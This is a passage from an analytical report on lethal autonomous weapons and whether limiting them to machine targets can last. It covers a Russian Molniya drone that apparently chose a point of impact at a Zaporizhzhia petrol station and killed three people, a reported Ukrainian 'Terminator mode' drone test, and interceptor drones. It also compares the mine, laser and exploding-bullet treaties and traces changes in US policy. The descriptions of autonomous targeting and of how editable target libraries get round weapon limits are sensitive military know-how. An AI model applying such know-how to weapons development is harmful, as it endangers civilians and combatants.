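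To select its own target, the software has to find objects that nobody has pointed out, sort them into types and pick one to attack. It does this by comparing what it detects with a target library. A simple pixel-lock doesn't need a library, because it can follow a tank, a drone or a running man equally well without identifying any of them.

Some drones can operate either semi-autonomously or autonomously. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can recognise a target, lock on and complete the attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Someone watching the explosion could not tell which mode it had used.

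Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reported in October that, according to Ukrainian soldiers, people still make the decision to attack, even with drones that find and follow targets by themselves. This is plausible for most attacks. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, machine vision had been used on a large scale only for the final approach, after an operator had chosen the target. But both armies have now tried to automate more of the attack.

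### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia seems to have tried letting a drone called the V2U select its own targets. Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes it as a strike drone that identifies and selects targets itself. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, had warned that Russia was using the V2U to train a neural network.

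On 1 July 2026 Beskrestnov reported that the same design had appeared in the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone that Russia already used widely. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) quotes him describing one with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reports that two days later he said Russian forces were using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and that drone detectors did not work on them. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones did not send.

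On 6 July a group of about six flew towards the city, and one exploded next to a petrol station. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that day, and the death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that station. It could stay on course without satellite navigation by comparing the view from its camera with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the station, its software was supposed to choose the exact point to hit, and its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and blew up there, before reaching any tanks.

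The evidence that no pilot was flying the drones is fairly strong. They had no antennas, and nobody detected radio signals from any of the group. A drone controlled through an optical fibre would also emit no radio signals, but it would need a spool of fibre, and Beskrestnov had found only a camera and a computer in the similar Molniya. The camera and computer don't prove that the drone selected a target, because it could have used both just to navigate. The conclusion that it selected a target depends on the code. The computer, a Jetson Orin module made by the American company Nvidia, was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which types of object the drone was meant to find and attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition software was readable.

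Outsiders have verified only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other Molniyas, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian experts and officials interpreted the code, and they have an interest in how the strike is described. Still, wreckage from several drones fits their account. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system.

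If the investigators are right, an operator chose the petrol station and the software would have chosen a tank within it, so headlines saying that the drone had chosen its own target were only partly true. Under the American definitions, a lawyer could argue that the Molniya was semi-autonomous because the operator had selected a specific target and the software only picked the point of impact. The opposing argument is that the software had learned to attack a general class of object, and that once the drone was in the air nobody could see what it had found or stop it. If it had strayed to another street with similar tanks, it might have attacked those.

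Whichever definition applies, the software was looking for an object, and three people near the target died. A rule that no weapon may select a person would not have prevented this, because the target library did not include people. A rule allowing only uncrewed targets might not have either, since a propane tank has nobody aboard, although it is hardly a machine in the sense that a missile or a drone is. The limit's supporters have always accepted that people near a target might die, but this is less tolerable when the target is a full gas tank in a city.

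The target was also civilian. A petrol station that serves ordinary drivers is not a lawful target unless the enemy is making military use of it, and there is no public evidence of such use here. The ICRC's proposed list of military objectives by nature would have ruled the station out, but a limit that only separates objects from people would not have. Beskrestnov told an interviewer in September that Russia loads Molniyas with the features of particular buildings as well as vehicles, according to Lenta.ru. Many buildings have people inside, and an image does not show whether they are soldiers.

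Autonomy may not have caused these deaths. Whoever programmed the drone sent it to a petrol station, and a pilot with a working link could have done the same. A pilot might even have steered round the building and hit the propane, which could have killed more people. The strike therefore doesn't show that software selects targets less well than a Russian operator. It also doesn't show a limit failing, since there is no sign that Russia ever restricted these drones to military machines. It does support the critics who also want rules on where a weapon flies and whether its target is military.

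### Ten quadcopters in 2024

The best-known report of a Ukrainian drone choosing people to attack became public only on 10 June 2026. It came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. He said that around the middle of 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. By his account, the drones were in what he called "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications, searched with onboard AI and attacked what they found.

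Nobody approved individual targets or watched the attacks. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for this is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that the claim comes from one person in the industry and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published that August, calls that person's statements the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. A manufacturer may gain customers by describing a weapon as unstoppable. There was no video from the attack itself.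 The people who inspected the area later saw bodies and a damaged truck, but many other weapons were in use on that battlefield, so they could have credited the drones with hits by other weapons.

If the report is true, the drones attacked soldiers and a truck in the same test, so the army did not start with machines and move on to people. Their owners relied on the location to limit the harm and treated anything in that area as an enemy. Near a contested town at the front, this assumption may have been mostly correct, but it left no way to identify a wounded soldier, a surrendering one or a civilian who had stayed behind. Unlike the machine-target limit, this rule restricts where the weapon attacks but not what it attacks.

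According to Tom's Hardware, New Scientist described the flight as a one-off. One academic the magazine interviewed inferred that the test must have shown that human involvement in the decision is still militarily useful. Ten drones produced perhaps three hits, which is consistent with this, but nobody has said how many targets there were. The army may equally have stopped because the software was unreliable, because commanders feared for their own troops or because allies would have objected. Better software would fix the unreliability and might ease the commanders' fears, but it would not remove the allies' objections.

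### What Ukraine forbids

Ukraine has a rule against this, although descriptions of it differ. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits any use of AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's statement to Resilience Media that pixel-lock "helps us a lot with interception".

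Whether Ukraine has a machine-target limit depends on what the ban covers. If it protects only humans, Ukraine has such a limit, and a drone could search for tanks or other drones by itself. If it covers all autonomous operation, it is stricter than any machine-target limit, because a person must approve even an attack on another drone. UNITED24 Media says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The ban may therefore be an internal instruction, which a minister could change faster and more quietly than a law. It is unclear whether the ban was in force when the ten quadcopters flew.

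Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza, which describes him as a former defence minister, adds that there have been no reports of deaths from those attacks. His reported remarks do not specify what kinds of target the systems select. The tests could comply with a ban that protects only people if the drones look for radars or parked aircraft, but they would need an exception from a ban on all autonomous operation. Either way, Ukraine is building the capability that the rule restrains. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, other officials said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rules.

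### The human check on interceptors

Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that chase and destroy other drones. Ukraine still requires a person to verify the target, although interceptors are an obvious candidate for more autonomy. Most of their targets are too small to carry anyone, and many of the defensive weapons described earlier are allowed to attack uncrewed targets automatically. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptors, called ALITA. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it needs people "for now," but only at the last step.

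Interceptors have worked even with human approval. They achieve success rates as high as 95 per cent with AI assistance and account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. An interceptor usually has to chase its target, so the operator has more time to decide than a sailor whose ship is under missile attack. This suggests that requiring approval hampers Ukraine's defence fairly little, which would help to explain why Ukraine has kept it.

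The volume of attacks may change that. Ukraine said its interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, or about 1,065 a day (*Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many crews share the work, but raids come in bursts, and a single operator in charge of 64 interceptors could have too many targets to keep track of while some interceptors were still unused.

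Autonomous attack drones add to the pressure to automate interception. In late June, before the petrol station strike, Ukrainian crews used interceptors to bring down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia. According to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), the crews found them hard to detect. When defenders detect a drone later, the operator has less time to check it and more reason to let the interceptor attack without that check.

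Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the human check is already an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. In his account, an operator pleases everyone by correctly agreeing with the software but changes nothing by correctly disagreeing with it. That overlooks crews who stop an interceptor from hitting a friendly drone or a helicopter. His argument is close to Bode's about air defence crews and has the same weakness, because it describes an incentive but gives no count of how often interceptor crews reject a target.

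If Ukraine relaxes its rules to let interceptors choose which drones to attack, but keeps a person in charge of attacks on everything else, it will have adopted a strict machine-target limit during a war. If it relaxes the rule for strike drones at the same time, the distinction between machines and people will have had little influence on the decision.

### Crewed helicopters

Drones have also shot down crewed helicopters. In September 2025 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, announced the destruction of a Russian one. *Ukraine downs Russian helicopter with new drone* (Bar, 2025) describes the weapon as an interception drone. But Counter-IED Report's *Ukrainian forces destroyed airborne Russian Mi-8 helicopter with FPV drone*, apparently about the same attack, credits operators of the 59th Brigade with using an FPV drone, the ordinary kind that a pilot flies by video. So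 the case is weak evidence that anyone used an anti-drone weapon against a crew. If the drone was an interceptor, it was reused against a crewed target, but its operators still appear to have chosen that target.

Other cases involve strike drones. According to Nasha Niva, a helicopter was first lost to an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone in August 2024, near Donetsk. In November 2025 Ukrainian special forces said they had brought down a Mi-8 over Russia's Rostov region with a long-range attack drone, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine downs Russian Mi-8 helicopter with deep strike drone for first time*. It is unclear from the brief accounts of that attack how the drone was guided.

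In the clearest case, on 20 March 2026, the 59th Brigade's pilots downed a Ka-52 attack helicopter with a fibre-optic drone, as Defence Blog's *Ukraine downs Russian Ka-52 helicopter with FPV drone* reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian FPV drone downed Russian Ka-52 helicopter* adds that drones then returned to kill the crew. People chose the helicopter and, it seems, its crew as targets, so a machine-target limit would not have applied.

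Russia may have done something similar. Ukraine lost an Mi-24 helicopter on 17 December 2025, possibly to a Geran-2, a Russian attack drone. EurAsian Times' *1st Air-To-Air Kill For Russian Interceptor Drone?* calls the evidence largely circumstantial. Ukrainian attack helicopters now spend much of their time hunting drones, so their crews would face the same risk as the Yak-52 crews from an interceptor that selects its own targets.

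These cases do show that cheap drones can catch a helicopter. A drone pilot who marked one with pixel-lock could already leave the software to finish the attack.

### Did autonomy spread from machines to people?

The public record doesn't show Ukraine following the order sceptics usually describe, in which weapons are allowed to attack drones by themselves, then vehicles, and finally soldiers. If anything, an attempt to target people came first. The ten quadcopters reportedly attacked soldiers in 2024, whereas interceptors still needed a person's approval in August 2026. Russia's autonomous Molniyas came later than the Ukrainian test, and the reports about them mention tanks of gas, buildings and vehicles.

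Several kinds of autonomy seem to have developed at once from the same parts. Fedorov praised pixel-lock for interception, but Ukrainian companies also use it to guide strike drones. Ukraine's digital ministry counted more than 100 companies working on drones with machine vision. Russia has put the Jetson Orin module in attack drones and, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, in its new S-71M cruise missile. The module costs a few hundred dollars, and its makers designed it for robots and computer vision in general.

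Target recognition is more specialised than tracking. Software trained to find drones against the sky will not recognise a soldier in a trench until it is trained on pictures of soldiers. Ukraine's defence-technology programme Brave1 gives companies thermal and ordinary footage of aerial targets, according to a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced. This footage would help an interceptor much more than a drone that hunts infantry. But both armies have also filmed an enormous number of attacks on soldiers, so a shortage of pictures is unlikely to prevent this training for long. A limit on target types therefore has to be built into the target library and the rules for changing it.

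Sceptics could reply that defensive weapons still made further autonomy easier. People used to AI steering a drone into a tank may have found it easier to accept AI choosing the tank, and interceptors keep engineers, factories and money in the same industry. This is reasonable, but the argument concerns falling resistance to autonomy in general, which a rule requiring companies to start with machines would not have much affected.

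Supporters of the limit can point out that armies appear to make little use of weapons that select their own targets. Ukraine has had a very strong reason to abandon human approval, yet the only reported attack in which its drones selected soldiers by themselves involved ten quadcopters. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had made good progress with partial autonomy, but that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

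It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the rule. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that AI drones need complex new algorithms, a lot of computing power and data, and long testing. If those were the main obstacles, the rule has held Ukraine back little so far. The Molniyas are a sign that the obstacles are shrinking, because the heavy computing happens during training and a cheap module can then run the finished software in the air. But the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia hit the wrong building on its way to a fixed target, and soldiers who hide and run are much harder to find and hit.

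## Have other rules that separate objects from people lasted?

Ukraine's ban on autonomous attacks is too recent, and perhaps too informal, to show how long such a rule can last. Three older laws restrict weapons that harm people but still allow armies to use similar weapons against equipment. They are an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets, a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and a 1997 treaty on landmines. Their drafters and later lawyers therefore had to decide when an attack on an object becomes an attack on a person.

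### A bullet made for ammunition wagons

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later it changed the bullet to explode on contact with something soft, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database. In this early case, a small change to the trigger turned a weapon for destroying equipment into one that would explode on hitting a person. Russia did not want to use the new bullet or let its rivals have it, so it proposed a ban.

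The governments that signed the declaration agreed "to renounce, in case of war among themselves" certain projectiles, as quoted by Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies. The ban covers any projectile that weighs less than 400 grams and either explodes or carries an inflammable substance. It applies whatever the target, so on paper it forbids firing a small exploding bullet at a wagon as well as at a soldier.

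That strict version lapsed after the invention of military aircraft. In both world wars, air forces fired explosive and incendiary rounds far lighter than 400 grams at enemy aircraft. By the 1990s American lawyers regarded the weight limit as obsolete and reported that the ICRC agreed. The ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states because they have long accepted it in practice, describes a narrower rule that prohibits the "anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*).

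Governments had first agreed not to fire exploding bullets at all, and then came to accept firing them at machines. The rule separating objects from people therefore loosened an earlier ban. Some exploding bullets were also fired at people. By 1938 Germany had an exploding rifle round that it described as being for training and observation, to avoid protests that it was meant for use against troops. German aircraft and snipers later fired it.

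The modern dispute concerns a 12.7 mm multipurpose round designed by the Norwegian company now called Nammo. It weighs about 43 grams and contains an explosive, an incendiary mixture and a hard tungsten core. Parks, an American military lawyer who defended the round against the ICRC, explained that it is built to go off shortly after hitting metal such as the skin of an aircraft. The delay makes it very unlikely to explode in soft tissue. But soldiers can fire the same round from a heavy rifle at either a truck or its driver.

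In August 1998 the ICRC fired some of these rounds into blocks of glycerine soap, a stand-in for flesh, and reported that some exploded. American officials replied that the ICRC's own photographs showed the rounds had not exploded, that they came from an old batch, and that the makers had designed the round for hard targets. The ICRC was judging the rounds by their effect, while the Americans relied mainly on their design. Body armour makes the boundary between objects and people harder to draw, since a hard plate could start the fuse just before the bullet enters the body.

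The customary rule has lasted as law, but compliance cannot be measured because nobody has counted how often soldiers have fired the round at people or how often it has exploded inside them. The rule also restricts less than a machine-target limit would, since a sniper may aim the round at a person provided that it does not explode in the body.

### Lasers that damage sensors and eyes

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" for sale at an arms fair. In its sales leaflet, Norinco recommended the device for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially anyone aiming through a sight, and for damaging electronic sensors. The US Army was preparing to buy a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to detect and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck (1996), who followed the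 negotiations as a lawyer for the ICRC, describes both devices in her account of them, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

The United States at first opposed a ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes an American delegate arguing in January 1995 that a ban would cause too many difficulties for legitimate military lasers. After pressure from members of Congress and Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September. Governments adopted the protocol six weeks later, before any army had used such a weapon on the battlefield.

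The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether blinding is "their sole combat function" or only one of several. Negotiators added the words about functions because they disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans thought it covered a weapon with blinding as one of several functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by adding a second function to a blinding laser, such as damaging cameras. A machine-target limit would need similar wording to cover a drone that normally attacks tanks but has another mode for attacking soldiers.

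The ban on blinding laser weapons does not cover blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. This exception works well for cameras, because a soldier watching the picture on a screen keeps his sight even if the laser destroys the sensor. But a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars passes through the lenses without damaging them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call this incidental. Sharkey's objection to robots that shoot at rifles is much the same, because a rifle, like a pair of binoculars, is too close to the person holding it to be a separate target.

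The main test is therefore what a weapon was designed to do. A separate article covers use and requires armies to take all feasible precautions against blinding people, including training their soldiers. Ten governments also wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The production ban was left out, so a government can legally build and store blinding lasers.

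The early record was good. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser in October 1995, while talks continued, and Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its device by 1996. Doswald-Beck noted that governments were following the purpose of the protocol instead of exploiting the exception for optics, and found no evidence of other programmes. No army is known to have deliberately blinded soldiers with lasers on a large scale since then. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody publishes an annual count of violations and one soldier's eye injury could easily go unreported.

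In the meantime, lasers have become much more powerful, and armies have begun using them to burn through drones. These lasers could also blind a person, but the protocol does not ban them because their purpose is to destroy machines. So far, allowing lasers that attack objects has not led armies to openly bring back weapons designed to attack eyes, which is encouraging for supporters of a machine-target limit.

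### Which mines the 1997 treaty bans

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. Mines designed to be set off by a vehicle remain legal.

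Anti-vehicle mines remain legal under the Mine Ban Treaty even if they have an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when an enemy soldier tries to lift or disarm it. The device makes a weapon against vehicles also work as a weapon against people. *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* explains that, to keep the exception narrow, the treaty describes the device as one that reacts to attempts to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". The paper is by Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

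The word "intentionally" has caused a long argument. A farmer who hits a buried mine with a hoe disturbs it by accident. The campaign contends that if this can set off the mine, the treaty bans it as an anti-personnel mine, whatever its manufacturer calls it. It takes the same view of anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses, such as a tripwire or an upright rod that explodes the mine when tilted, because a person on foot can trigger them. Some governments classify mines by what they were designed to hit, and answer that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all.

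Canada's law goes beyond the treaty's wording. According to Justice Canada, it covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, while the treaty covers only those "designed" to be. A soldier who modified an anti-tank mine so that a footstep would set it off would therefore be breaking Canadian law.

At the final talks on the Mine Ban Treaty, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States tried to widen the range of weapons the treaty would permit. It asked for a new definition that would let it keep some anti-tank weapons containing anti-personnel devices. The other governments overwhelmingly rejected the American amendments, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States never joined the treaty.

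Governments then spent several years discussing separate limits on anti-vehicle mines, in a UN forum where any government could block a decision. The talks ended in 2006 without an agreement. In March 2026, weapons experts reported that American forces had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran, according to *Understanding Landmines* by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. If the reports are right, this was the first major American use of anti-tank mines since 1991. The mines can self-destruct hours or days after landing, which endangers anyone nearby. Critics of rules based on target type worry about this sort of danger, since a mine meant for tanks can still kill villagers.

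### What the mine ban achieved

Of the three laws, only the mine ban has detailed figures on compliance. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites several from the latest Landmine Monitor. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines in total. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Some governments outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. Until 2025, the United States had used anti-personnel mines only once since the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it had stopped making new ones, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

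Landmine Monitor found that five governments had recently laid new anti-personnel mines: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Only Ukraine belongs to the treaty banning them. Unidentified forces also laid mines along the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are both members. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. This figure measures suffering more than compliance, because many of the explosives were old and many of those who laid them had never accepted the ban.

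### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Members must give six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty still has 162 members, including new ones such as Lebanon.

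All five gave Russia's war against Ukraine as their reason. Russia had never accepted the ban and used mines heavily in the war, and its minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Mines slow attackers and steer them towards places where artillery and drones can hit them, which is valuable to a small country with a long border.

The treaty's rules on leaving may have hastened the departures. A member at war when it gives notice stays bound until the war ends, a clause meant to stop governments from abandoning the rule in wartime. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian defence institute, that the five left while they could still do so lawfully. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons could also lead governments that fear a war to leave before it starts.

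Ukraine had waited too long to leave the treaty, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it, arguing that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion when Ukraine joined. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Delval and Rogers also find Ukraine's argument hard to sustain, since the treaty's purpose is to restrain armies at war.

The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts. Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to make new ones. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) puts Finland's planned production at a million, almost nine times the 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. A sceptical analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian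 information service, suggests that the governments mainly wanted to show their resolve, and that the mines could harm their own citizens more than an enemy.

American policy has changed even more often, because a president can change it alone. The Obama administration barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled that rule in 2020 because, according to the White House, it could put troops at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden brought back strict limits in June 2022, but in late 2024 his administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in two batches. It approved the second twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center.

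On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, dropped the Biden rules. The memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, removes all geographic limits, including those on mines used against people, and lets regional commanders approve the use of mines. But it keeps a technical limit on how long mines stay dangerous. Every mine that American forces activate must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it if that fails.

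### A slipping boundary or a rejected rule?

The departures are cases of repeal. The five governments told the United Nations that they no longer accepted the ban, gave their reasons and waited six months. None of them stretched the definition of a vehicle to include soldiers or secretly fitted its anti-tank mines with more sensitive fuses. Ukraine's attempted suspension is also closest to repeal, but Ukraine had no right to suspend the ban and had already been laying mines. The argument over tripwires and tilting rods comes closest to widening, but it dates from the 1990s and played no visible part in the departures.

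| Law | How it separates people from objects | Record | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | At first by weight and contents; now by use against people and effect in the body | No figures; widely accepted use against aircraft | Widening to machines, then some reuse against people |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | By design, with a duty to take care in use | No known large-scale violation, but no regular count | Nothing clear so far |
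| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | By design, though campaigners look at effect | Over 55 million mines destroyed; 162 members | Repeal by five members; attempted suspension by Ukraine |

Armies were free to use anti-vehicle mines throughout this history, and that freedom did not weaken the ban. This doesn't fit the sceptics' usual prediction that permission to attack machines gradually becomes permission to attack people. The pressure on the ban came instead from the limits of anti-tank mines, which do little against soldiers on foot, who can walk past them or dig them up. In his memo, Hegseth gives protection from "both enemy armor and dismounted threats" as a reason for having mines.

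A government facing an infantry invasion may therefore find that a rule allowing attacks only on machines doesn't meet all its needs. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, both armies rely heavily on drones to stop soldiers on foot, so they would still be tempted to let software look for people even if it were allowed to attack tanks and other drones.

The treaty lost only about 3 per cent of its members, but the loss may still be worrying because they were among those most likely to have to fight a major land war. A ban is easy to keep for a country that does not expect to be invaded. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so the threat was evidently not enough by itself to make every neighbour leave. However, Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's and runs through remote country.

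The repeal was at least public, so campaigners, allies and parliaments could object, though they failed to change the outcome. They would not have that chance with a limit that exists only in an internal instruction.

### A fuse and a target library

The comparison with mines is weakest on verification. An engineer can take an anti-tank mine apart and measure how much force sets it off. Many need well over 100 kilograms of pressure, so a person can usually step on one without exploding it. To use these mines against people, an army would have to alter them one at a time, and anyone who later dug one up could see the change.

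An autonomous drone's target library is a file. Training software to recognise soldiers takes time, but an army could then add soldiers to the libraries of a thousand drones within minutes, without changing how the drones look. Ukrainian experts could read the Molniya's target list because it was unencrypted, but they learned only what that drone was set to target on the day it flew. Outside inspectors of weapon software would have to deal with encrypted lists and with lists that can be changed after an inspection.

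Destroying stockpiles also slowed the return of mines. Finland gave up its anti-personnel mines when it joined the treaty banning them, so it now has to find manufacturers, buy a million new ones and wait for deliveries, all in public view. Deleting a target class from a drone destroys very little, because the drone remains and a copy of the target class may survive on another computer. A government that repealed a machine-target limit could therefore have weapons for attacking people on the same day.

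Mines may also become more like drones. In his memo, Hegseth encourages the services to buy systems that a soldier can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off afterwards. If such a system used sensors to tell vehicles from people, a setting could determine whether it was an anti-vehicle mine or an anti-personnel mine. That would make the treaty's test of what the mine was "designed" for much harder to apply.

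Attacks on people by autonomous weapons may also be easier to justify than mines. A mine with a simple pressure fuse cannot tell a soldier from a child and may still work decades later. A drone's battery runs down within hours, and its software might become able to distinguish some fighters from civilians. Governments that condemn mines as indiscriminate could decide that a sufficiently accurate drone is acceptable. The moral objection to letting a machine select a person would remain, but the mine ban was motivated mostly by harm to civilians.

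The laser protocol has lasted without inspections, even though one device can often damage both a sensor and an eye. That suggests a limit on target type can sometimes last without a visible difference between permitted and forbidden weapons. But an army that gives up blinding lasers can still shoot the soldiers it would have blinded. An army that gives up autonomous attacks on people may have no equally good way to reach enemy soldiers when jamming cuts its pilots off from their drones.

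## Are governments widening or narrowing the exception?

The United States is the easiest government to check, because it published its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, replaced it in 2023 and ordered another rewrite in June 2026. The 2023 version expanded what supervised autonomous weapons may defend without senior review, but it did not extend this exemption to weapons that select people as targets. The next version had apparently not come out by early December 2026. In the meantime, the Pentagon has hurried to buy anti-drone weapons, though buying them faster does not in itself give them more autonomy. Governments have also failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

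### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive exempted a supervised autonomous weapon from senior review if it defended a crewed installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft against a fast or massed attack. The weapon could choose any target, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version refers to "materiel targets" instead. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) judged that the substance had not changed, since the weapons may still target objects such as aircraft and missiles but not people. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his judgment is good evidence of what the group meant.

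| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a supervised weapon may select without senior review | Anything except a human | Materiel targets | Little or none |
| What it may defend | Crewed installations, vehicles, ships and aircraft | Those, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
| Where it may stand | With the people it defends | Elsewhere, connected by a network | Looser |
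| What it must be stopping | A fast or massed attack | The same, but with no such condition when it defends uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area | Stricter |
| Written record that a weapon is exempt | None | Before development and again before fielding | Stricter |
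| Reviewed weapon with substantially different targets | No explicit rule | New senior review | Stricter |

The biggest change concerns uncrewed vehicles. In 2012 the Navy would have needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on a ship with no crew. Scharre notes that it can now do so without special approval. The weapon still attacks the same kinds of target, so the exception hasn't widened in the strict sense. But the 2012 text let a weapon fire on a crewed aircraft by itself when the aircraft threatened people on a ship or base, and since 2023 it may also do so to protect an uncrewed vehicle. This is a modest case of scope creep, because the department is using a permission meant to protect people to protect equipment.

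Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, thought the new wording could be read very broadly. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, he said that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as "defending" the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them provided that it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have humans inside. The department would not have needed senior approval to build it.

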